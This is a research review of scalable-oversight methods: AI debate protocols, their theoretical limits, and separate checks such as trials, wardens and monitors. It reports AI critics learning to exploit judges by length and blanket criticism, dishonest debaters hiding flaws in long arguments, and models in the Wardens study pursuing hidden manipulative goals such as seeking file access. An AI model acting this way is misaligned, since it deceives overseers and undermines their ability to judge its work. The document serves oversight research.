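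These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit also restricts honest objections. Bob could explain the missing link about the logo in forty words, but he might need several hundred to show how the meaning of "layout" has drifted over twenty steps.

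Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. One prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to criticise every solution, sometimes pointing out skipped steps and sometimes quibbling over the wording of the question. An opponent like this would warn the release manager about every update, and she would have to find out which warnings were real.

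When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, letting the first debater reply to the critic raised final accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, and neither did Kenton and colleagues with their stronger judge, so replies may matter mainly for judges who can't evaluate a critique alone. The replies were unimpressive, and included words in capital letters and accusations against the critic.

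Kenton and colleagues also tried having the model write its solutions as numbered steps, with no opponent. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then declined quickly. They suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. The result shows that dividing an argument into steps won't necessarily protect a judge, although this wasn't a staged argument, because the judge saw all the steps at once.

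Researchers can imitate some effects of training with less computation by generating several answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* applies this method to debates about tasks whose answers can be checked. According to a summary by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a simpler test of why an opponent helps. An agent commits to a label for an image, such as the digit 7, and the judge sees only four of the image's 36 patches. In consultancy the agent chooses all four, and in debate an opponent chooses two. The researchers varied the agents' skill by having them choose at random from a larger or smaller set of their best options, a method called quantilization.

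With a fixed judge, a more skilful consultant chose the right label 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points less often across six sets of images, because it had learned which patches fooled the judge. Accuracy in debate hardly changed. But when the researchers trained the judge on the patches that the agents chose, debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy. The opponent seems to have protected the judge mainly from the judge's own blind spots, and a judge that had learned how agents select evidence needed less protection. A company could try something similar by training managers on past arguments whose outcomes it knows, but this would be harder than with images because the company would need many cases with an established right answer.

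### Two advisers who may change their minds

Debaters with fixed positions have to keep arguing even after they see that they are wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets debaters concede. Two models start with different answers and look for the crux, the premise or inference on which they disagree. After each exchange, each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

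The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers had started out right.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

A judge that picked at random between the advisers' two answers would be right half the time, so debate gave these judges no useful guidance about which adviser to believe. Disagreement resolution did better, but always taking the first answer of the more accurate adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Its advantage over debate also depended on the judge, and with one pair of advisers, stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

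The judge contributed very little to these results. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both advisers settled on the wrong answer, almost nothing prevented the judge from accepting it. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

They assume that the advisers are mostly reliable, and argue that a dishonest adviser would be about equally dangerous in either format. That seems doubtful for staged arguments. A dishonest Alice would never concede, while Bob, trying to be reasonable, might accept her steps one by one and then tell the manager that they agree. Bob would then be in the manager's earlier position, and the manager would have no one arguing against Alice. In ordinary debate, Bob at least keeps a reason to object.

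Looking for the crux could still be useful if the manager made the decision herself. Alice and Bob might agree on eighteen of the twenty steps and tell her that the conclusion depends on whether old code will fetch the logo. She could then spend her limited time checking that, though she would also need a way to catch flaws in the steps they both accepted.

### An experiment that would isolate the staging

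In nearly all of these experiments, judges knew which answers were in dispute before they heard any arguments, so the results can't show how much Bob helps by telling the judge early what conclusion an argument is leading to. The detective debates were a partial exception, because each side opened with favourable facts and made no accusation until later, but every participant saw the same openings. A search found no experiment that gave judges the same debate argument both step by step and outright.

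The image experiment comes closest, because only some of its judges could see the label that the agent was defending. For handwritten digits, trained judges in consultancy were right 94.4% of the time when they saw the label and 95.8% when they didn't. In one form of four-turn debate, seeing the label raised accuracy from 85.2% to 88.9%. But the patches of an image don't form an argument, and no judge had to accept one patch before seeing the next.

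A direct test would use real software updates whose security results are already known. The conclusion "this update can skip the test" would be true for half of them and false for the rest. Each update would come with a twenty-step argument for that conclusion, and all the arguments would be equally long and polished. Every argument for a false conclusion would contain a flaw known to the researchers. The researchers would randomly assign each judge to one of four presentations.

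| Presentation | What the judges do |
|---|---|
| Conclusion alone | Accept or reject the conclusion without hearing an argument |
| Conclusion first | Hear the conclusion, answer yes or no to each step, then decide |
| Conclusion last | Answer yes or no to the same steps, then hear the conclusion and decide |
| Divided steps | Each judge one step; a new judge then sees all the steps with those answers and decides on the conclusion |

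Comparing "conclusion alone" with "conclusion first" would measure the effect of the argument itself. Comparing "conclusion first" with "conclusion last" would isolate the effect of the staging, since both groups answer the same questions and differ only in when they learn what the questions are for. Researchers would have to make each comparison separately for true and false conclusions.

Dividing the steps among different people would test whether a judge's own earlier answers matter, because the person who decides on the conclusion would not have approved any earlier steps. However, someone who sees only one step may miss a change of meaning and approve a step that a reader of the whole argument would reject. As a check, another group could see the steps with answers copied from someone in the "conclusion last" group before deciding on the conclusion. They would have the same information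 as that person but no earlier answers of their own to stay consistent with.

Some judges will reject a step before they reach the conclusion. The researchers should keep these judges in the results and count them as refusing the conclusion, for the same reason that Freedman and Fraser kept the women who refused the first request.

The researchers would then repeat the three argued presentations with Bob present. If he helped judges only when the conclusion came last, he would be helping mainly by telling them where the argument was going, but if he helped just as much when they already knew, he would be helping mainly through his objections. The researchers could also tell half of the Bobs where the flaw was. If those Bobs won and the others lost, the hard part would be finding flaws. If judges still accepted false conclusions after an informed Bob had objected, the hard part would be making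 judges understand the flaw.

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 390 judgements in each group they compare. Four presentations, each with true and false conclusions, make eight groups, or about 3,100 final decisions, before the researchers add Bob or the people who judge single steps. More judges wouldn't remove every error, because biases can push them all the same way, as *Confirmation bias* warns. The researchers should therefore include some false conclusions that people already tend to believe and some true ones that they tend to doubt. Model judges would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues' results give little reason to expect models to respond as people do.

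## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

An honest Bob can't show the release manager the flaw in an obfuscated argument because he doesn't know where it is. Since 2023, theorists have designed debate rules that either make the flaw easier for him to find or let him win without finding it. These rules require Alice either to write out her whole argument or to make one that would still hold if a few of its parts were wrong.

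Under all of these rules, Alice announces her conclusion before anyone examines a step, so she can't wait until step twenty to reveal where the argument is going. The rules are meant to keep a correct ruling on one small claim from producing a wrong verdict on a large one, which can happen in recursive debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her complete reasoning in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

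Bob's task is long but no harder than Alice's. The theory assumes that he can predict how people would judge each step, so he can check the steps until he finds a bad one. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the reasoning takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The judge's work stays the same however long the argument is.

People often disagree about a step, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would call its flaw clear. If Bob objects, the judge polls people about that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

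The size of the poll depends on K, which measures how much the final answer depends on individual judgements. If the chance of a yes to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a yes to the whole shifts by less than K points. For a chain in which every step must hold, K is about the number of steps. The poll grows with K squared, so a twenty-step chain needs about 400 times as many answers as an argument with a K of 1. With noisy judgements, the protocol saves the judge work only if K is far below the square root of the number of steps, which rules out such chains. The constants in the proof are so large that, even with a K of 1, the formula gives about 20 million answers to settle one objection. The theorem therefore describes how the poll grows but isn't a practical guide to its size.

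The main drawback is that Alice has to write out everything. For a software update, she would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. Sometimes no document of feasible length would be enough. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that any justification of the rule that people could check would be about as long as the data.

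The guarantee also covers only the verdict, so it doesn't prevent the slanting that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes.

### Estimates in place of accusations

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to splitting a claim into subclaims step by step. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob chooses which subclaim to attack. In this version, Alice, the prover, splits the claim and chooses which subclaim to continue with, while Bob, the estimator, only estimates how probable each subclaim is.

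Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the original claim is true. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim too, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

Alice gains points if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. The number of points depends on the size of his error, and Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. In the last round, the error is the difference between Bob's estimate and the human's answer. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between his estimate for a claim and what his estimates for its subclaims imply, so he can lose points by contradicting himself.

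Suppose exactly one of the agent's twenty steps is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the update can't safely skip the test, and gives each step a 95% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that 95% is too low. She gains 0.05 points if the step is true, which happens 19 times in 20, and loses 0.95 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She would do no better by saying that 95% is too high. Under the ordinary rules, Bob would have to guess which step is false, and Alice would win 95% of the time.

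This also spares the judge from deciding whether a step is 99.9% or 100% certain, as she might have had to in the 2020 experiments. She only says whether the last subclaim is true, and Bob's small errors show up in the average score over many debates.

The calculation assumes that Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she secretly knew that step thirteen was false, she could pick it, say that 95% was too high, and gain 0.95 points. A reader raised this case in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same abilities, as when they are copies of one model. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from, she shouldn't be able to hide much from him, though a much stronger Alice could still defeat him.

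### Stability

Bob can use the same 95% estimates to attack a sound argument. Suppose all twenty steps are true, but Bob says the update is unsafe because exactly one of them is false. His estimate for each step is only five points too low, yet together they support a false conclusion.

The rules try to deter such lies by raising the stakes each round. The developers choose a number, ρ (rho), and the points at stake are multiplied by it from one round to the next. In a debate with a single split and a ρ of 4, Alice earns 0.0625 points if she is right and Bob honestly agrees. If he lies about the twenty-step argument, she earns only 0.05, so he does better by lying. If supporting the lie required him to misjudge at least one subclaim by 25 percentage points, he would do worse, because Alice could pick that subclaim and earn at least 0.25.

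An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if the following holds for every error rate ε:

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

This must hold however the errors are related. In a chain of twenty steps, each step can have just a 5% chance of being wrong even when it is certain that one of them is wrong, so the chain is stable only if ρ is at least 20.

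The July 2026 revision corrected this definition. The earlier version had Bob estimate the probability of each subclaim conditional on certain previous ones being true or false, while the new one uses each subclaim's overall probability. Under the earlier version, Bob's lie about a sound twenty-step argument requires him to say that the last step is certainly false if the first nineteen are true, which is a huge error. With overall probabilities, all his errors are small.

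Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe. Alice may miss the reward for honesty if her argument is sound but fragile, but she gains nothing by making a false argument fragile. UK AISI describes the protocol as giving no answer to a fragile query. A company using it for updates would therefore run some unnecessary tests, which is usually better than skipping a necessary one.

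The safety guarantee still has limits. For any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average score low if she often gives wrong answers, but this doesn't guarantee the right outcome in every debate. Bob also has to adapt to Alice's strategy, so developers would have to update him several times for each update to her. His computing needs grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split. One factor in the bound is 8 to the power of that number, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion billion for twenty.

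The proof also doesn't show how to find this Bob. It builds him with a procedure that repeatedly consults the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him. Guan and Hou trained small models under these rules, and the models barely learned to debate. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou don't think the failure refutes the theory.

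### Letting Bob object to the shape of an argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules for the same class of problems. As before, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob then calculates how easily errors in those statements could overturn her verdict. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds taken from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

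Bob can do this without knowing which subclaims are false. He needs to understand only how the subclaims support the conclusion.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with their majority rule for published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17 in 66, slightly more than one in four.

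If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake overturns the majority. Bob may then have only a one in fifty chance of picking the bad paper, although the rule and the number of papers have not changed.

Both results use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the verdict if Alice were wrong about all of them. In the 66-paper case, any 17 of the supporting papers form such a block. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions.

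With 66 supporting papers, the best weight for each is 1/17, which gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If exactly two thirds of a large number of papers are supporting, the sensitivity is 4. With 50 supporting papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's verdict is wrong, the subclaims she has misjudged must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the verdict. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a subclaim from it. A decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity, calculated with the correct answers, is at most ρ.

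These rules give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly always wins, whatever Bob does. If Alice gives a wrong answer, an honest Bob has a known minimum chance of catching her on that question, whatever she does. Neither honest player has to adapt to the other's strategy, which should make training easier.

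### Chains in which every step must hold

The agent's case for the update has twenty steps, and all of them must be true. Each step is a sensitive block by itself, so the sensitivity is 20. In general, a chain of q steps has a sensitivity of q, and Bob has a 1 in q chance of finding a single false step, so his calculation gives him no advantage over picking a step at random.

Bob's odds get worse with each round of splitting, because he has to pick a false subclaim every time. With a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in ρ^d. The table shows this minimum for one level and for three, and roughly how many debates he would need for a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer at least once.

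| Alice's argument at each split | Sensitivity | Minimum chance, one level | Minimum chance, three levels | Debates needed, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers, when a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 | 190 |
| 20 steps, all required | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers, when a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
| 99 steps, all required | 99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 2.9 million |

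Splitting a claim into 99 parts three times produces 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level. If every part is required, random sampling is no better than checking them all. If Alice has two thirds of the parts at each level and needs only half, the relevant number is 4³ = 64, even though the full argument is the same size.

The developers choose the limit, so they could allow chains by setting it at 20 and running more debates. For one level of twenty steps, this would take longer than having the manager check every step, because Bob would need 59 debates for a 95% chance of finding a single false step. With a limit of 4, the agent loses as soon as it presents its argument, whether or not the steps are true.

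Arguing against the update is much easier than defending it, because a debater who defends a long chain has to be right about every step. If Alice says that the update needs the test because step thirteen is false, only an error about step thirteen can overturn her verdict, so the sensitivity is 1. An honest debater who can name a false step therefore passes any limit on sensitivity.

### Sound arguments that lose

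These rules would have rejected Hobbes's proof from Euclid, because each proposition depends on earlier ones and one false proposition could invalidate the theorem. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes objected that the difficulty had been to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and that a protocol that ignores both kinds doesn't do that. Barnes admired the technical work but thought it didn't solve the original examples. Irving agreed with much of the criticism.

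Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural when people have to use their judgement. When every piece of evidence depends on someone's opinion, an argument that fails if one piece is wrong deserves suspicion. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue similarly that because people make mistakes, a result that a few wrong answers would reverse doesn't mean much.

This defence is persuasive for the manager's twenty steps. If she is only 95% sure of each and has no other evidence, she has good reason to refuse the release even if nobody finds a flaw. But fractional block sensitivity doesn't depend on how reliable the individual answers are. If she could check each step well enough to be 99.99% sure of it, she could be at least 99.8% sure of the conclusion, and the sensitivity would still be 20. The defence is therefore much weaker when each step is nearly certain.

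Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling the two kinds of claim separately. Debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest. For the update, a program could search the changed files for network code while the debaters argue about whether the absence of such code matters. Some claims fit neither method. Contracts, for example, depend on human interpretation, yet misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

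Alice could also rebuild her argument so that it no longer depends on every part. Suppose she offers nine separate reasons to think the update is safe, such as a trial on a copy of the system and the record of similar updates, under a rule that five good reasons are enough. If she says all nine are good but the update is unsafe, at least five must be bad, so Bob has a better than even chance of picking a bad one at random. This works only if the rule is correct. If one of the nine reasons is that the invoice template contacts no outside server, and that is false, the other eight may not make the update safe. Alice can make almost any argument stable by adopting a lenient rule, so people have to examine the rule before the debate starts.

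Asking more people about each step doesn't make a chain stable. If three people judge each of the twenty steps by majority vote, two wrong answers out of sixty can still reverse the verdict when both are about the same step. If people make mistakes independently, each with a 5% error rate, majority voting raises the chance of correct rulings on all twenty steps from 36% to 86%. But three people who have read the same misleading description will probably make the same mistake.

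Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol also relies on pieces of evidence being independent. It adapts John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, in which several parts do the same job and the majority decides. The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that separately. The forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists this as a reason debate may fail on loosely defined research tasks, since existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that tend to be wrong together.

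Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, also in the discussion of prover-estimator debate, proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof but the judge can't, and they argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

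If an argument is stable enough, the judge may not need an opposing debater. Chen and colleagues designed protocols in which a single AI system proves to a judge that it has carried out a task correctly, and the judge checks a small sample of the human judgements the system relied on. One set works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. The protocols don't assume that one of two debaters is honest and as able as the other. But they require the full procedure to be fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice decide how to split each claim as the debate goes on.

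### A limit that cleverer rules can't avoid

Li and colleagues' lower bound applies to other arguments as well as chains, and to any way of choosing subclaims. They treat human judgement as a black box, so Bob can ask it questions but can't see how it works or infer one answer from another.

Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and there are d levels. A judge and an honest Bob working together, who want to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − e, need at least this many answers:

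(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

Being right 90% of the time about three levels of twenty-step chains requires at least 6,400 answers. If the sensitivity at each level is 4, the minimum drops to 52.

The proof starts from a case in which Alice is right and the questions that Bob and the judge would ask about it. If they ask too few, there must be a sensitive block whose questions they hardly ever ask. Changing the answers in that block makes Alice wrong, but unless Bob and the judge happen to ask one of those questions, they see exactly what they saw before and reach the same verdict. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different, because one answer would settle twenty steps that all depended on the same question.

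The bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which a person may have to judge only one step, because it also counts the judgements that Bob looks up or predicts for himself. Under those rules, Bob may have to go through the entire argument. Debate can therefore move almost all of the work from the person to the AI, but it can't reduce the total below the bound.

The black-box assumption is strict, and a real Bob would know more than it allows. He might have learned from past updates that faults tend to occur where new templates meet old code, and look there first. The bound doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw, if there were one. Mathematicians checking a proof about prime numbers may be in that position, but nobody trying to factor a huge number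 is. Li and colleagues likewise think that further progress will need a way around the black box, but they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as some classical proof methods would require.

### When the judge is wrong about a step

All these guarantees rely on treating the human's answer to the final question as correct. They ensure only the verdict that people would reach if they answered every question at the bottom of the argument and combined the answers by the agreed rule. That verdict can be wrong if people would answer some of those questions wrongly.

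Suppose everyone at the company wrongly believes that an invoice template can't fetch anything from the internet. Alice claims that the new template contacts no outside server. Bob picks that claim, the manager approves it, and Alice wins. Polling fifty colleagues would give the same result. In prover-estimator debate, Bob would lose points for correctly giving the claim a low probability, so he would learn in training to predict the manager's mistake instead.

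UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out over many rounds of training, but worries about systematic errors like this one. Researchers can measure systematic errors in mathematics, where they can compare people's answers with the correct ones, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. UK AISI also leaves open how small the systematic error has to be.

Stable arguments offer some protection, but it weakens with depth because the error rate can grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a 1% chance of error in each answer at the bottom could, in the worst case, become a 64% chance of a wrong verdict at the top. The worst case requires errors to fall where they do the most damage. Ordinary mistakes probably wouldn't, but training rewards a debater for finding such places. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that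 when AI agents do research, training pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always find cheerful-sounding claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to suit her case. If Bob predicts the judges' biased answers, he loses points because his estimates may contradict one another. If he doesn't, he loses points for disagreeing with the judges. Irving accepted that such a bias could make the verdict wrong even without a debate, if people answered every question in the argument.

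*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, such as 1%. Before the debate, a saved copy of Bob fixes which questions these are, and the judge tests the copy on sample questions to check that it stays within its share. During the debate, Bob can replace the judge's answer to any of these questions with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive the judge being wrong about any 1% of questions.

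It is unclear which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer them towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. If the limit covers every question the company might ever ask, the twenty questions about a single update are a tiny part of the total, so Bob could overrule the manager on all twenty and Alice could never defend a sound release. A reader of Irving's post raised a version of this problem, using questions about whether computer programs ever stop.

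Another objection was that nobody can measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. One suggestion in reply was to give some of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time and compare the results, which would catch hasty mistakes but not false beliefs that the experts share. The other was to raise Bob's share until the protocol stops producing useful answers, and then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection a company can have while still getting useful answers, but not whether it is enough to cover the manager's actual mistakes.

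## Checking the conclusion apart from the argument

Most debate rules can't correct a false belief that everyone at the company shares, such as the belief that an invoice template can't fetch anything from the internet. But if an engineer installs the update on a copy of the company's system, opens an invoice and watches the network traffic, she will see the system request the logo from an outside server, whatever her colleagues believe.

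The engineer doesn't need to read the twenty steps, so it doesn't matter to her how well a mistake is hidden in them. A company can check a conclusion separately from its argument in several ways, which differ in cost and in the faults they catch.

### A view recorded before the argument

The easiest check is to ask the release manager, before the agent begins, how likely it is that the update can skip the test, and why. Suppose she writes 5%, because updates that touch templates have usually needed the test. If she says 90% after the twentieth step, the company can ask her which step dealt with that reason. If none did, she may have accepted an unsupported leap or a change of meaning, or agreed out of habit. Also, if the steps together prove that the update can skip the test, an initial estimate of 5% means that her doubts about the individual steps should have added up to at least 95%.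 Her written estimate can therefore reveal small doubts that she ignored one at a time.

Without a record, she would have to rely on how sure she feels at the end, which is a poor guide. When people in Carro and colleagues' study heard a single consultant, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier evidence that prompting people to think for themselves reduces over-reliance on AI more than giving them explanations does.

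Writing down an estimate can also make it harder to revise. Language models tend to keep an earlier answer when they can see it, and a person who has written down 5% may want to defend that number. A colleague could keep the note until the person has decided. Even then, a difference between the note and the decision shows only that the person changed their mind, possibly with good reason.

### The conclusion stated first

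The company could also require the agent to state its conclusion first, that the update can skip the security test. As in debate, the manager could then compare each step with that conclusion, which would help her notice shifting meanings and missing links.

Stating the conclusion first helps less with small doubts, which the judge still has to add up, and doesn't help with a flaw that nobody can locate. The size of the benefit is still unknown.

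### A different judge for each step

If twenty engineers each judge one step of an argument without seeing the other steps, none of them will accept a step just to be consistent with their earlier answers. But they also can't notice when a term changes meaning between steps or when a link between steps is missing.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

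Small doubts also go unrecorded if the engineers only tick boxes. If they give probabilities instead, someone can combine them. Another person should then read the whole list and decide whether the conclusion follows if every step is true.

### A judge who has not heard the argument

A fresh judge gets the conclusion, the code and the company's records, but none of the agent's steps. The agent's wording and the order of its questions can't influence this judge, and neither can a flaw hidden among a thousand claims. If the judge is a model, the company can get a fresh one just by opening a new conversation.

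The judge's answer is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge. An engineer who has never worked on invoices may be guessing, and one who shares the false belief about templates will make the same mistake as the manager. The company can also accidentally spoil the check, for instance by giving the fresh judge a summary that the agent wrote. If the judge says no, the company still doesn't know which step is wrong.

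### Predictions tested against facts

An engineer can run the update on a copy of the system and check that it contacts no new servers, requests no new permissions and handles logins as before, as it should if the update is safe. This test can expose a false conclusion whatever is wrong with the argument, even if the error is a false belief that everyone shares, as long as the fault in the update affects something the engineer measures.

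*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses how many passed checks justify accepting a claim. In its example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks a randomly chosen requirement, such as a speaker's available hours, against fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, however persuasive the AI is.

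Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones by mistake. An organiser who checks one of the 20 requirements at random each time needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding the conflict, the same number as for one false step among twenty. If she misreads one check in a hundred and rejects the schedule at the first apparent failure, a perfect schedule has a 55% chance of surviving all 59. Checking each requirement once is better, because a perfect schedule would survive 82% of the time. Watching the update's network traffic is better still, because one observation covers all the files.

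A successful trial supports the conclusion but not the argument. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined models' correct answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of these answers came from shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. The true share may be higher, because the automatic detector caught only about 61% of the shortcuts that human experts identified.

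At least one of these answers was certain. The problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, and a model tried primes near the right size until the product matched. The model skipped the intended number theory, but its answer had to be right because no other set of primes has that product. When a model instead guesses an answer from a few cases, the answer could still be wrong.

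The practical danger for the company is that someone will reuse the steps of the agent's argument. Even if an update passes its trial, another team shouldn't rely on the agent's statement that none of the changed files handles passwords, unless the trial also checked that.

### A private warning during the conversation

The company could instead give the manager an AI adviser that reads her conversation with the agent and privately warns her about manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such an adviser, which they call a warden, on 120 people. They published their hypotheses in advance. The warden can't see the other model's private reasoning or block its messages.

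Each participant made decisions in four conversations, two of them with an AI that had a hidden goal. For example, a hiring consultant favored the weaker candidate, and a coding agent sought access to the user's entire home directory. Participants made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some would have made that choice without any persuasion, but that applies to both groups, so the 35-point difference is good evidence that the warden helped. The reduction was 39 points for file access, 45 for an investment decision, 38 for a business pitch and 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

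The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring conversations, it often misclassified a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some of this caution did little harm, since people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the particular files it needed.

The value of a warden depends on how common manipulation is. If 100 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, these rates imply that a warden would prevent 35 successful manipulations and spoil about 77 good decisions. That could be worthwhile for a company if one unsafe release is far worse than one unnecessary test. If nearly all of its agents are honest, the false alarms may outweigh the benefit.

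In simulations where models stood in for people, a warden no more capable than the model it protected cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. A company might therefore get useful warnings about a strong agent from a much weaker model. However, Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single simulated person predicted human decisions well.

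Like an opposing debater, a warden could tell the manager early where the agent's questions are leading. But it reads the same steps she does, so it could miss the same hidden flaw. The manipulative models in the trial also hadn't been trained to get past a warden. The researchers don't yet know how much of the benefit came from the content of the warnings and how much from people knowing that something was watching.

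### A monitor that looks for direct support

Hu and colleagues built a monitor to stop models from accepting a rumour based on a series of accurate posts that don't prove it. A classifier sorts the posts by whether each one, if accurate, would prove the rumour, only make it plausible, count against it, or have no bearing on it. For example, delayed flights and crowded terminals make it plausible that an airport has closed, while an official closure notice would prove it.

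The monitor raises an alarm when no single post would prove the claim but the series as a whole strongly favours it. In a series of eight posts, the favourable ones must outnumber the unfavourable ones by at least two. After an alarm, the model judging the claim sees a warning and may answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false".

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor with four small models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, counting "uncertain" as a refusal to accept. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the posts used real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced the names and generated new posts.

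These gains look less impressive given that a judge that refused every claim would score about 66%, since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the posts with invented names, and each scored lower on those with real names. The experiment also introduced the warning and the "uncertain" option together, so their effects can't be separated.

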